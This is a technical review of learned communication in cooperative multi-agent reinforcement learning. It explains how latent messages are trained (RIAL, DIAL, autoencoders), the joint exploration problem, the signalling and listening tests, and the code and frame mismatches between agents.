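# Learned communication in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: what latent messages encode and how receivers decode them

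## What agents see, what they send and how the channel is trained

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act as a team. Each agent observes its surroundings, acts, and learns from a reward that depends on what the whole team did. Often no single agent observes enough to act well, so researchers give the agents a communication channel and let them learn what to send. The messages are usually short lists of numbers whose meaning nobody specified in advance, so researchers need experiments to find out what information the messages carry and how the receiving agent uses it.

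*Latent Telepathy* (Wang, Zheng and Wu, 2026) starts with an example of two ground robots searching a building. One has turned a corner, and its camera shows that something blocks the corridor ahead. The other is still behind the wall and is about to drive into that corridor. Its own sensors can't warn it about the obstacle. Overhead cameras and a central computer could, but only while both robots stay inside the area the cameras cover. Otherwise, the robot that has seen the obstacle (the sender) has to tell the other robot (the receiver) about it.

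An agent's observation is what it perceives at one time step. Here each observation is partial, meaning that it covers only some of the state of the world. An agent that saw the whole state would not need reports from others. The two robots also share a reward. If the team loses points whenever either robot drives into a dead end, the sender gains by warning the receiver even when the sender's own path is clear. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees only part of the state.

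### The loop, written out

The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it with a set of agents, a set of states $S$, and a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent $i$. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. An observation function gives the probability of what the agents then observe. The problem is cooperative because the agents share a single reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, where $\mathbf{a}$ lists all their actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) surveys more general models in which each agent may have its own reward function, and the cooperative case is the one where these functions are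 all the same.

Researchers add a set of possible messages to this model. They could instead treat sending as another action and receiving as another observation. Amato notes that the two descriptions are equivalent, but separate messages are easier to reason about. In the setting of Foerster and colleagues, a message has no direct effect on the world or the reward, so it can increase the reward only by changing what a receiver does.

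With messages included, one time step $t$ runs as follows, in a slightly shortened form of the notation that Wang and colleagues use:

1. Agent $i$ receives its observation $o_t^i$.
2. It computes a message $m_t^i = f(o_t^i)$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and puts it on the channel.
3. It draws an action $a$ from its policy, with probability $\pi_i(a \mid o_t^i, M_{t-1}^i)$.
4. The world moves to a new state and the team receives a reward $r_t$.

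A policy is a rule, here a neural network, that maps the information available to an agent to probabilities over its possible actions. The set $M_{t-1}^i$ holds the messages that agents within radio range of agent $i$ sent one step earlier. Training searches for policies that maximize the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ sets how much later rewards count.

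The subscript $t-1$ on the incoming messages means that they arrive one step late. Suppose the sender's camera first catches the obstruction at step 20. The sender computes a vector from that picture and sends it in the same step. At step 21, the vector enters the receiver's policy together with the receiver's own picture, which still shows only wall. At ten decisions a second, the delay is a tenth of a second, which hardly matters for a pile of rubble. It matters more if the sender is turning, because the message then describes the scene from the sender's previous heading.

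Writing the message as $f(o)$ is a simplification because it leaves out earlier observations. Under this formula, a robot that saw the obstruction five seconds ago and has since looked away cannot report it. Amato likewise warns that a policy which reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history. Many systems therefore use a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication*, found that such networks are also commonly used to produce messages. The formula is still the right place to begin, since most of what follows concerns the choice of $f$.

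A team whose members cannot communicate has far fewer policies available to it, and Amato gives a count that shows the scale. Suppose four agents, each with four actions and five possible observations, act for ten steps. If each agent uses only its own history, there are about $10^{23{,}517{,}968}$ deterministic ways for them to act. If each can use everyone's history, the exponent grows from 8 digits to 29. Most of the extra policies are surely useless, but they include "take the other corridor when my teammate sees rubble", which the receiver cannot carry out without some kind of channel.

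*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) lists four things that communicating agents have to determine: what a message contains, when and to whom it is sent, how the receiver interprets and combines incoming messages, and how it uses the result. Much work on latent messages fixes timing and recipients in advance by having every sender broadcast at every step, which leaves content and interpretation to be determined.

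### Why agents rarely send what they see

In theory, a team does as well as any team can if every agent shares its observation at every step, provided that communication is instantaneous, free and noiseless. Amato traces this result to work from 2002. The loop above does not meet the first condition, because its messages arrive a step late. The other two conditions fail for more practical reasons.

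Bandwidth is the obvious reason to compress messages. The simulated robots of Wang and colleagues have small cameras, 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, so one frame is 12,288 numbers. Two more numbers for position bring the raw message to 12,290, while the compressed message they propose has 66, including position. At ten steps a second, each sender would transmit roughly 123,000 numbers a second uncompressed or 660 compressed, and a real camera would make the gap far larger. They consider the raw image infeasible to send over a radio link and use it only for comparison.

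The burden on the receiver gets less attention, but it would remain even if radio capacity were unlimited. Every incoming message becomes input to the receiver's policy. Zhu and colleagues observe that concatenating all the messages loses no information but can greatly enlarge that input, and the systems they found doing this mostly send single values or short vectors. If five teammates each sent a raw frame, the receiver would get more than 61,000 numbers per step. While still learning to drive, it would have to learn to find the few pixels that show a blocked corridor, in images taken from other positions, with only the team's eventual success or failure as a training signal.

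So agents send a latent vector, a shorter list of numbers that a neural network called an encoder computes from an observation. In the example above, the encoder takes in 12,288 numbers and puts out 64. Engineers don't assign meanings to the 64 numbers. One may rise as an obstacle gets closer, or "obstacle close" may correspond to a particular combination of twenty.

A decoder turns a latent vector into another output, such as an approximate copy of the original picture. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the output reproduces the input. Its loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is typically the squared difference between input and output, averaged over many observations. For an observation $o$, encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, this difference is $\|o - D(E(o))\|^2$. Because the decoder receives only the short latent vector, the encoder can lower the loss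 only by keeping the information most useful for rebuilding the input.

A receiver usually learns to act on a message without reconstructing the sender's observation. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021), the decoder belongs to the sender and serves only to train the sender's encoder. The receiver feeds the message into its own policy network and learns from reward which actions work well with which vectors. A low reconstruction loss is therefore evidence that the message contains the information, but little evidence that a receiver can extract or use it.

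### Where the training signal comes from

A message function needs some signal to learn from. Four arrangements recur:

- **Reward alone.** The sender treats its message as one more action and keeps whatever messages preceded high team reward.
- **Gradients from receiver to sender.** During training the receiver's error passes back along the channel into the sender's network, which shows the sender how each number should have differed.
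- **A self-supervised task.** The sender's encoder learns from the observations themselves, for instance by reconstructing them, while the policies learn from reward.
- **An encoder frozen beforehand.** Engineers train the encoder first and then stop changing it, so that only the receiver still has anything to learn about the messages.

Foerster and colleagues introduced a method of each of the first two kinds. They also explain why reward alone is a weak training signal. A useful message brings no reward unless the receiver already interprets it correctly, and a sender whose good message is ignored learns not to send it again. Lin and colleagues use a self-supervised task. Wang and colleagues train the encoder on a different self-supervised task, predicting the next frame's latent vector from the current one and the action taken, and then freeze it. The last two arrangements can use the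 same loss, but freezing the encoder keeps the code from changing while the receiver learns to read it.

That difference matters because all the agents usually learn at once. For each agent, the others are part of the environment, which keeps changing as they improve, a problem known as non-stationarity. A channel adds to this problem because a vector that meant "blocked" before a weight update may mean something else afterward.

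Training can also be centralised or decentralised. In centralised training, the networks or losses may use all agents' information, although each agent later acts on its own. This is common because most training takes place in a simulator, where one program already holds every agent's observations. In decentralised training, each agent learns only from what it observes and receives itself. Passing gradients from receiver to sender requires centralised training, because an error in one agent's network has to reach another's. Learning from reward alone works with either. Lin and colleagues train their agents in a fully decentralised way, each with its own weights and autoencoder.

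Many systems share weights by training one network and giving every agent a copy. Amato counts this as centralised because the agents must pool their learning, even if no agent sees another's observations. The robots in *Latent Telepathy* all carry the same frozen encoder, so they also have a shared component, which independent learners lack.

### Two ways to misread a faithful message

What they have in common is a code. Suppose two agents train separate autoencoders on the same kind of pictures, and both reach a very low loss. Their vectors can still be mutually unintelligible, and a little algebra shows why. Take a trained encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, and any invertible matrix $A$. Replace the encoder by $AE$ and the decoder by $DA^{-1}$. The new pair reconstructs every picture exactly as before, because

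$$DA^{-1}(AE(o)) = D(E(o)),$$

yet every message has changed. If $A$ merely swaps two coordinates, the number that used to track the distance to an obstacle might now track the colour of the wall. The reconstruction loss is the same for both versions, so it gives training no reason to settle on one of them. Call this code mismatch: the agents' numbers stand for different things. Lin and colleagues acknowledge it in passing when they write that agents "need not use the same symbols to mean the same things". Their receivers can cope because each incoming message keeps its own place in the input, which allows the network to learn a different reading for each teammate. A receiver that averages its messages has no such option, and neither does one that meets a new teammate.

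The problem extends beyond small robots to language-model agents, some of which now pass internal vectors to each other instead of text. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), agents that run the same saved weights can often share these vectors directly. Variants of a model may need an alignment step if their vectors differ in width or if fine-tuning has given them different geometries.

Identical encoders remove code mismatch completely, but they don't remove frame mismatch, which arises because agents observe from different poses. A robot's pose is its position and heading. Its camera gives an egocentric observation, one laid out around the robot's own position and, often, its heading. "Three metres ahead" has a definite meaning only relative to a frame of reference, which consists of an origin and a set of axes. For an egocentric observation, the sender's pose supplies both. The receiver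 has a different pose, so "three metres ahead" of it is a different place.

When two robots face each other across a barrier with two openings, the opening on the sender's left is on the receiver's right. If the sender sees that its left opening is blocked, it can transmit a vector that encodes this perfectly. But a receiver that interprets left as its own left will turn right and drive into the obstruction every time. A more accurate encoder would not prevent this.

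If the robots always faced each other, the receiver would learn from reward to go left when it got a "left" message, and the message's dependence on the sender's frame of reference would go unnoticed. If they instead faced each other in half of all episodes and faced the same way in the other half, and the receiver couldn't tell which, the same vector would call for opposite actions equally often. A receiver that relied on it could do no better than chance. The message would still contain all the information about the obstacle, but the receiver would need to know the sender's pose to use it.

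Wang and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. They write that a latent vector could encode a hazard to the sender's north-east, but the receiver could not locate the hazard without knowing where the sender was. Because a compass direction assumes shared axes, the receiver lacked only the origin, so the researchers attached the sender's relative position to every message. When headings also differ, the receiver has to undo a rotation as well as a shift. Fixing one mismatch does not fix the other. Two robots that agree on a map and a compass but trained their encoders separately still cannot decode each other's vectors.

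## Messages learned from reward alone

Foerster and colleagues introduced two methods for learning messages in 2016. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), agents learn messages from reward alone. Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) passes gradients from receiver to sender. Researchers still use both methods as baselines.

In RIAL, each agent has a recurrent network that estimates Q-values, where a Q-value is the total future reward expected from making a given choice now and choosing well afterwards. The network has one output for each action and one for each message. The agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest values, but occasionally picks at random to explore. Training then moves the Q-value of the chosen message towards the reward that followed plus the best value available at the next step. The sender therefore gets feedback only on the message it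 sent, and that feedback doesn't show whether a poor result came from the receiver misreading the message or from bad luck.

DIAL replaces the choice of message during training with a direct connection between the two networks. For a channel that carries one bit, the sender's network outputs a real number $m$, and the receiver's network takes in

$$\hat m = \text{logistic}(m + \text{noise}),$$

where the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After training, the sender transmits 1 if $m > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Because $\hat m$ is an ordinary input to the receiver's network, the receiver's error can pass back through it to the sender's weights. The error here is the gap between the receiver's Q-value and its training target, so the sender learns to send whatever makes the receiver's predictions more accurate. The noise prepares the agents for rounding. It drowns small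 differences near the middle of the range, so the sender learns to push $m$ far to one side or the other.

The first test was a riddle about prisoners and a light switch. Each day a warden puts one randomly chosen prisoner in a room with a switch, whose position is the only message. The prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has visited, which earns the team 1 if true and −1 if false. With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL with shared weights found it fastest. DIAL's agents used the two switch positions to show whether one or two prisoners had visited before, which is all a visitor needs to know after the second day. With four prisoners, RIAL agents that each trained their own network did no better than agents without a channel.

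Foerster and colleagues also used images of handwritten digits. In one game, two agents exchanged one bit per step and then had to name each other's digit. DIAL learned a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL failed to learn. In a second game, where the reward depended on the colours and parities of both digits, RIAL kept fluctuating around poor solutions.

They explain the difference with a smaller game. Agents 1 and 2 each see a random bit, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Agent 1 sends a message, agent 2 chooses an action $a_2$, and the reward is $(-1)^{s_1+s_2+a_2}$. Until agent 2 can interpret the messages, rewards of +1 and −1 are equally likely after every message, so RIAL's updates to the sender average out to zero. DIAL's updates also depend on how agent 2's prediction responds to the message, given agent 2's bit and action, so the positive and negative cases need not cancel.

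### Why useful messages are hard to find

The difficulty appears even in a simpler game with no neural networks. The world is in one of two equally likely states. The sender sees the state and sends one of two messages, and the receiver sees only the message and takes one of two actions. The team earns a reward of 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise.

There are $2^2 = 4$ deterministic sender rules, each assigning a message to each state, and 4 receiver rules, which makes 16 pairs. Only 2 pairs always succeed. In another 2, the sender distinguishes the states but the receiver takes the wrong action for each message, so the team always fails. In the other 12, the sender sends the same message in both states, the receiver ignores the message, or both, and the team succeeds half the time.

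With four states, four messages and four actions, the sender and receiver each have $4^4 = 256$ possible rules, which gives 65,536 pairs. To always succeed, a pair needs a sender that uses a different message for each state. There are $4! = 24$ such sender rules, and exactly one receiver rule works with each. So 24 of the 65,536 pairs always succeed, or about 1 in 2,700, compared with 1 in 8 before.

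Rarity would matter less if agents earned something for partial progress. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the sender sends message A in state 1 and in state 2. Let $u$ and $v$ be the probabilities that the receiver takes action 1 after message A and after message B. The expected reward in the two-state game is then

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)(u-v).$$

The first bracket measures how much the message depends on the state, and the second how much the action depends on the message. Differentiating gives $\partial J/\partial p = (u-v)/2$ and $\partial J/\partial u = (p-q)/2$. If the receiver ignores the messages, then $u = v$ and nothing the sender changes can affect the reward. If the messages are uninformative, then $p = q$ and nothing the receiver changes can affect the reward either, so it gets no learning signal to start using them. Untrained agents typically start close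 to both conditions at once. This is the joint exploration problem, in which each agent's learning signal depends on the other having already learned something.

In this symmetrical game the agents can still escape, because small accidental values of $p-q$ and $u-v$ reinforce each other. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) points out that other tasks offer no such escape. Suppose state 1 occurs 70% of the time, and the sender sends B with probability 0.55 in state 2 and 0.45 in state 1. Message B then raises the probability of state 2 from 30% to only 34%, so the receiver still does best by always taking action 1, and the slightly informative message earns no extra reward. Many training algorithms also give agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, to keep them exploring, and this pushes the messages back towards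 noise.

Game theorists call uninformative messages babbling. In simulations in *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a reinforcement learner that began by babbling eventually sent highly informative messages, though never fully revealing ones.

### Messages that nobody reads

Agents can also look as if they communicate when they don't. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, had two agents play one-round games with new random payoff tables each time. Each agent had its own table, which gave its payoff for every combination of the two agents' actions, so their interests overlapped only partly. Both agents saw both tables, exchanged messages and then acted simultaneously.

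After training, an agent's message predicted its own next action. Lowe and colleagues measured this with mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated and grows as one reveals more about the other. The mutual information was 0.20 in games with two actions per agent and 0.51 in games with four. They then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before it arrived, so that what an agent sent could not affect the other agent. The mutual information was nearly the same, at 0.20 and 0.49. In the original runs, changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of the two-action games and 98% of the four-action games.

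The correlation arose because the network computed the action and the message from the same hidden layers. To choose an action, those layers had to sort inputs by the action they called for, so the messages reflected the same sorting, even when Lowe and colleagues left the message output untrained. When they gave messages a separate network, the mutual information fell to 0.03 and 0.12.

Researchers therefore distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a comparison of game theory with reinforcement learning, describes positive signalling as mutual information between state and message and positive listening as a causal effect of messages on actions. In the two-state game above, positive signalling means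 $p \neq q$ and positive listening means $u \neq v$, and the team gains nothing unless both hold.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train afterwards to recover some fact from the messages, and it can detect only positive signalling. In the runs with scrambled messages, a probe could have predicted the sender's action better than chance from messages that never reached anyone. A corruption test checks whether the receiver behaves differently when researchers replace the messages with zeros, noise or messages from another episode. If the receiver behaves the same, it isn't using the messages, even if a probe can recover information from them.

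A corruption test can also mislead by making useless messages look useful. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail when its messages are replaced with zeros only because it never saw such inputs in training. Using messages from another episode reduces this risk because the receiver has seen similar vectors, but they may still conflict with its own observation in ways that never occurred in training. To measure how much a channel adds to reward, Lowe and colleagues recommend training one team with it and another without it from the start.

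Even a clean corruption test shows only that the receiver depends on the message, not which fact in the message matters. A good case for communication therefore also needs a probe. A more direct test is to send a message that should have a predictable effect and check whether the receiver responds as expected.

The agents in this experiment could see both payoff tables, so messages could add little information, and Lowe and colleagues do not claim that the failure is common. Researchers still report both properties. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an episode in which one agent finds its prey and broadcasts, and a teammate that cannot see the prey turns around on the next step. A single episode is weak evidence, but the paper also measures how much reward the team gains when communication is switched on.

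### Paying agents to use the channel

Eccles and colleagues turned the two properties into extra training objectives. The sender's objective is to maximise

$$\lambda H(\bar\pi) - \big(H(m \mid x) - H_{\text{target}}\big)^2,$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, $\bar\pi$ is the sender's average distribution over messages, $x$ is its history and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term pays the sender for using the whole range of messages. The second keeps the message fairly predictable in any one situation, with a target of about half the maximum entropy. Eccles and colleagues first tried to maximise mutual information directly, but this gave poor results.

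The receiver's objective is to maximise

$$\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x) - \bar\pi(a \mid x')\big|,$$

where $x'$ is the same history with the messages removed and the second policy is a learned estimate of how the receiver would act without them. It pays the receiver for letting messages alter its behaviour.

In the two-state game, the first objective pushes $p$ away from $q$ and the second pushes $u$ away from $v$, so each agent has something to learn from the other. Neither objective favours useful messages. A sender could satisfy the first by reporting something irrelevant to the task, and most ways of reacting to messages do harm. The objectives are meant only to get the agents to start using the channel, after which the team reward can improve the code.

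Eccles and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, the sender saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols, and the receiver saw another digit and had to name the sum of the two. Without communication, the receiver can be right one time in ten. In the second, Treasure Hunt, treasure lay at the bottom of one of four tunnels. One agent could easily find it but couldn't reach it, while the other could reach it but would have to search the tunnels. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the agents learned to communicate usefully, and the average Treasure Hunt reward over all runs. No run without a communication channel ended with a Treasure Hunt reward above 13.

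| Extra objective | Useful communication, digit sums | Useful communication, Treasure Hunt | Treasure Hunt reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.5 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.2 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.9 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.1 |

The order of events in the digit task fits the derivatives above. With the listening objective, the reward that the sender could gain from the channel rose before the reward that the receiver could gain. With the signalling objective, the order was reversed.

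Eccles and colleagues also checked that the treasure hunters relied on the messages by overriding the channel, in a typical successful run, with the symbol that most strongly indicated one tunnel. The receiver reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 without the override. The code was crude, however, because the sender reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. When it wasn't, the receiver had to search the other three.

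In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, Bhatt and Buro (2021) reran Treasure Hunt with their own implementation. Without an extra objective, 5 of 12 runs succeeded, compared with all 12 when the signalling objective was added. Adding the listening objective brought no further gain. They also used a three-state game to show how agents get stuck on a poor code. In state 2, one action was nearly as good as the best one and lost less reward if the receiver had misjudged the state. The same action was the right one in state 3. Once the receiver took it in both states, the sender had little incentive to distinguish them, and many pairs of independent learners ended up using one message for both.

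Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, measured how much of the difficulty lies in the search. They simulated two robot arms manipulating one bar, with the target hidden from one of them. The target had four possible values, and the channel carried two bits per decision, just enough to name one. Over 25 runs, a hand-written sender that named the target reached a success rate of 0.94. A learned sender with the same four symbols reached 0.56, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.49 of a team without messages. This learned sender received gradients from the receiver, as in DIAL, so gradients alone did not solve the problem. RIAL did somewhat better, at 0.69.

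Chauhan and Bera then started new runs from agents that had already trained with the hand-written sender. The agents had to learn a new message code, but the receiver already acted on messages, and success rose to 0.86. The comparison slightly favors the new runs, because they also started with trained arm movements and had twice as many training steps in total. It still shows that two bits were enough and that the sender could usually find a code once the receiver acted on messages. An autoencoder instead gives messages content before any receiver can read them.

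The same methods nearly always succeeded on another task, in which a ground vehicle had to reach a goal that only an aerial observer could see. The success rate was 0.998 for RIAL and 0.93 for agents with the objectives of Eccles and colleagues. One plausible reason is that the vehicle team had much less to gain from a strategy without messages, whereas the arms could succeed about half the time without them. The arms would then be like the receiver in the 70% example, which gains nothing by acting on a weak signal.

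### Success without shared concepts

Even if a team passes all these tests, so that its messages carry information and its receivers act on them, the messages may still mean something quite different from what researchers assume. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, replicated a game in which two agents see the same two photographs. The sender is told which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver, which sees the photographs in random order, must pick the target. The photographs always show different kinds of object, drawn from 463 kinds such as beavers and bayonets, so naming the object would solve the game.

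The agents succeeded in every test game. When Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the image data with random noise, the agents still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, such as two different beavers. Agents trained on this version scored 83% on new photographs and 87% on noise.

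The symbols seem to have expressed comparisons, perhaps something like "the one with more of this property", where the property was some low-level feature of the input. When Bouchacourt and Baroni made the other member of a noise pair the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The agents' internal representations agreed closely with each other but only loosely with the original image data. The sender represented two photographs of avocados very differently, although they were similar in the input, and represented a cabin in a field and a telephone almost identically.

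Noise images exposed the agents' reliance on low-level features, because they removed the objects and left those features. A corruption test would have missed it, because the receiver did need the symbol. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) notes that agents can win such games by hashing, which means computing a short fingerprint of the pixels. This kind of comparison works best when both agents see the same things, which is rarely true of two robots in different corridors.

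### Agents that cannot read their own messages

In the two-state game, two codes work perfectly. If two agents take turns as sender and receiver, they may use a different code in each direction. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,000 runs of this game with simple learners that kept separate records for sending and receiving. Every pair learned to coordinate almost perfectly. Yet in 51% of exchanges, the sender would have taken the opposite action if it had received its own message, which is about the rate expected by chance when nothing links the two directions.

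The mismatch did no harm until a third agent joined. After another 10,000 episodes, the enlarged groups averaged only 0.80 of the maximum reward. When three agents all interacted from the beginning, they reached 0.99 of the maximum and agreed on the meaning of their signals in 98% of exchanges, and they could then accommodate a fourth agent. Three agents did not develop a reliable common code if two of them never interacted during training.

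In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in neural networks that also had to move around. Two agents on a small grid had to pick up the more valuable of two items together, but each could see the value of only one. At each step, each agent sent the other one of four symbols. Agents that had trained as a pair succeeded in 98.7% of episodes, but agents paired with exact copies of themselves succeeded in only 6.5%. Each agent had learned to interpret its partner's symbols, but training never required it to interpret its own.

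Two changes to training let agents communicate successfully with copies of themselves. Sometimes pairing each agent with its own copy during training brought success to 96.8% with both the partner and the copy. Training three agents together gave 97.7% success with other agents and 94.4% with copies, even though no agent had practised with its copy. The third agent probably helps because an agent's inputs don't identify its partner, so it has to interpret messages from both of the others by the same rule, which makes their codes more similar.

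These remedies work within a group that trains together. On the vehicle task, Chauhan and Bera paired the sender from one training run with the receiver from another, and success fell from 0.98 to 0.14. They then relabelled the symbols to translate between the runs, but even their best relabelling left at least 77% of the gap, so the codes differed in more than their choice of symbols.

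## An autoencoder that ties the message to the sender's observation

Lin and colleagues avoid the joint exploration problem, in which sender and receiver each wait for the other to learn, by training the sender's messages without reward. Each agent learns to compress its observation into a message from which a decoder could reconstruct it, and broadcasts that message whether or not any other agent has learned to read it. Agents then need reward only to learn how to use the messages they receive.

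In the two-state game of the previous section, this keeps $p$ away from $q$, so the receiver's derivative $(p-q)/2$ is no longer zero. The signalling objective of Eccles and colleagues does the same, but a sender can satisfy it by reporting any fact that varies, whereas reconstruction requires the sender to fit as much of the observation as it can into the message.

### One time step

In RedBlueDoors, one of the tasks, two agents move around a 10-by-10 grid with a red door on one side and a blue door on the opposite side. Each agent sees only the 3-by-3 patch around itself, as an image. Both agents earn a reward of 1 if the red door opens before the blue one. If the blue door opens first, they earn nothing and the episode ends. Suppose one agent has just opened the red door and the other is standing beside the blue one.

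At step $t$, the image encoder, a four-layer convolutional network, turns the sender's image into a feature vector $\phi(o)$. The main text gives the vector's length as 128, although the layer sizes in the appendix would make it 288. The sender's policy uses this vector to choose its next action. A second network, the encoder of the communication autoencoder, reduces the same vector to ten numbers. The sender rounds each number to 0 or 1 and broadcasts the ten bits, which allow 1,024 different messages.

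Because the message comes from a side branch, the policy keeps the full feature vector however short the message is. According to Canesse, Goupil and colleagues in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, many systems instead use one latent vector for both the message and the policy, so shortening the message also gives the policy less information.

During training, a decoder takes the same ten bits and outputs an estimate $\hat\phi(o)$ of the features. The loss is the squared error

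$$L = \|\phi(o) - \hat\phi(o)\|^2.$$

In a small example, the features are (0.8, 0.1) and the message is one bit. The encoder outputs 0.7, which rounds to 1, and the decoder turns the 1 into (0.9, 0.0). Both features are off by 0.1, so the loss is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

Training improves the encoder using the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the encoder's output moved slightly. Rounding makes this gradient zero. If the output moved from 0.7 to 0.71, the bit would still be 1 and the loss would still be 0.02, so the encoder learns nothing. *An In-depth Analysis Of Discretization Methods For Communication Learning* (Vanneste, Vanneste and Mets, 2023) describes the same problem for discrete channels in general.

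Lin and colleagues use a common workaround, the straight-through estimator. The program rounds as usual when it computes the message, but computes gradients as if the rounding had not happened. If $z$ is the encoder's output, one can write the rounded value as

$$q = z + \text{sg}[\text{round}(z) - z],$$

where sg, for stop-gradient, marks a quantity that the program treats as a constant when it computes gradients. The value of $q$ is exactly $\text{round}(z)$, while its derivative with respect to $z$ is 1.

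Suppose the decoder in the small example is $\hat\phi = (0.1 + 0.8q,\ 0.3 - 0.3q)$, which gives (0.9, 0.0) when $q = 1$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $q$ is $2(0.1)(0.8) + 2(-0.1)(-0.3) = 0.22$. The straight-through estimator passes this derivative to the encoder unchanged, so a gradient step lowers the encoder's output slightly from 0.7.

That direction is slightly wrong because the sender can transmit only 0 or 1. A message of about 0.85 would fit better than 1, but a 0 would decode to (0.1, 0.3), with a loss of 0.53. If the encoder's output fell below 0.5, the derivative would become −1.24 and push it back up. The estimator's direction is therefore biased, but it tends to correct itself when the error becomes large. The decoder is also learning, and can move its answer for 1 closer to (0.8, 0.1), which removes the push to lower the encoder's output.

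*Discrete Communication Learning via Backpropagation on Bandwidth Limited Communication Networks* (2020) describes another way to get gradients past discrete messages. It uses randomised encoding and decoding to make a discrete channel mathematically equivalent to a continuous one with added noise. Like DIAL, this method is meant to carry gradients through the channel from one agent to another. The autoencoder method instead rounds the message between a sender's own encoder and decoder, so no gradient leaves the agent and training can remain fully decentralised.

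At step $t+1$ the ten bits reach the receiver, which shares no weights with the sender and has no access to the sender's decoder. A linear layer turns each incoming message into a vector of 32 numbers. The receiver joins these vectors end to end, and a network called the message encoder turns the result into 128 message features. The receiver appends these to its own image features and feeds both into a recurrent network, which outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. Training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than the network had estimated.

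The receiver learns that opening the blue door after certain patterns of bits earns a reward. Each message depends only on the sender's current view, so once the sender walks away from the red door, its messages describe the floor. The recurrent network therefore has to remember the information about the red door from earlier messages.

Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* that agents trained with an autoencoder "learn and discard their decoder network". Some later systems keep the decoder. Sur, Raghavan and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogenous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a receiver that decodes the sender's observation and previous action from the message. This is possible because all their agents share the same network weights. However,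 the decoded observation is still relative to the sender's position.

### A target that is itself learned

The loss compares the decoder's output with the image encoder's features, not with the picture itself, so the decoder doesn't have to reconstruct every pixel. But the image encoder is trained at the same time, and nothing in the loss prevents it from producing the same vector $c$ for every picture. The decoder could then output $c$ regardless of the message, and the loss would be zero even though the message carried no information.

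The loss can also fall without any change in the messages. In the miniature example, halving the features to (0.4, 0.05) and the decoder's output to (0.45, 0.0) reduces the loss from 0.02 to 0.005. If the encoder doubles its input to compensate, the sender still transmits a 1 in the same situations as before. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the message is informative unless something fixes the scale of the features.

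Training can drift in this direction only if the gradient of the reconstruction loss reaches the image encoder. A program can prevent that by treating the target as a constant, $\text{sg}[\phi(o)]$, and also stopping the gradient at the autoencoder's input. The reconstruction loss then trains the autoencoder without changing the features. Lin and colleagues don't mention stopping the gradient in either the main text or the appendix of their paper. They say only that they optimise the reconstruction loss jointly with the policy's loss. Their released training code would show whether they stop the gradient.

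If the gradient does flow, the policy is the main protection against the image features becoming constant, because it uses them too. An agent with constant features could not see walls or doors and would lose reward. This protects the content of the features but does little to preserve their scale, since the policy network can compensate for smaller inputs with larger weights.

One of the three tasks, the CIFAR game described below, lacks this protection. Each agent has to name what is in the other agent's picture. Its own picture doesn't help with that, so the reward doesn't encourage it to keep its own features informative. Complete collapse clearly didn't happen there either, because the agents did much better than they could have by guessing from constant messages, but the formula alone doesn't explain why.

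Stopping the gradient would also have a drawback. The image encoder would then learn from reward alone, so nothing would train it to retain a fact that mattered only to a teammate. If the features lacked that fact, the decoder could reconstruct them perfectly from a message that omitted it, because this design only requires the message to be faithful to the features.

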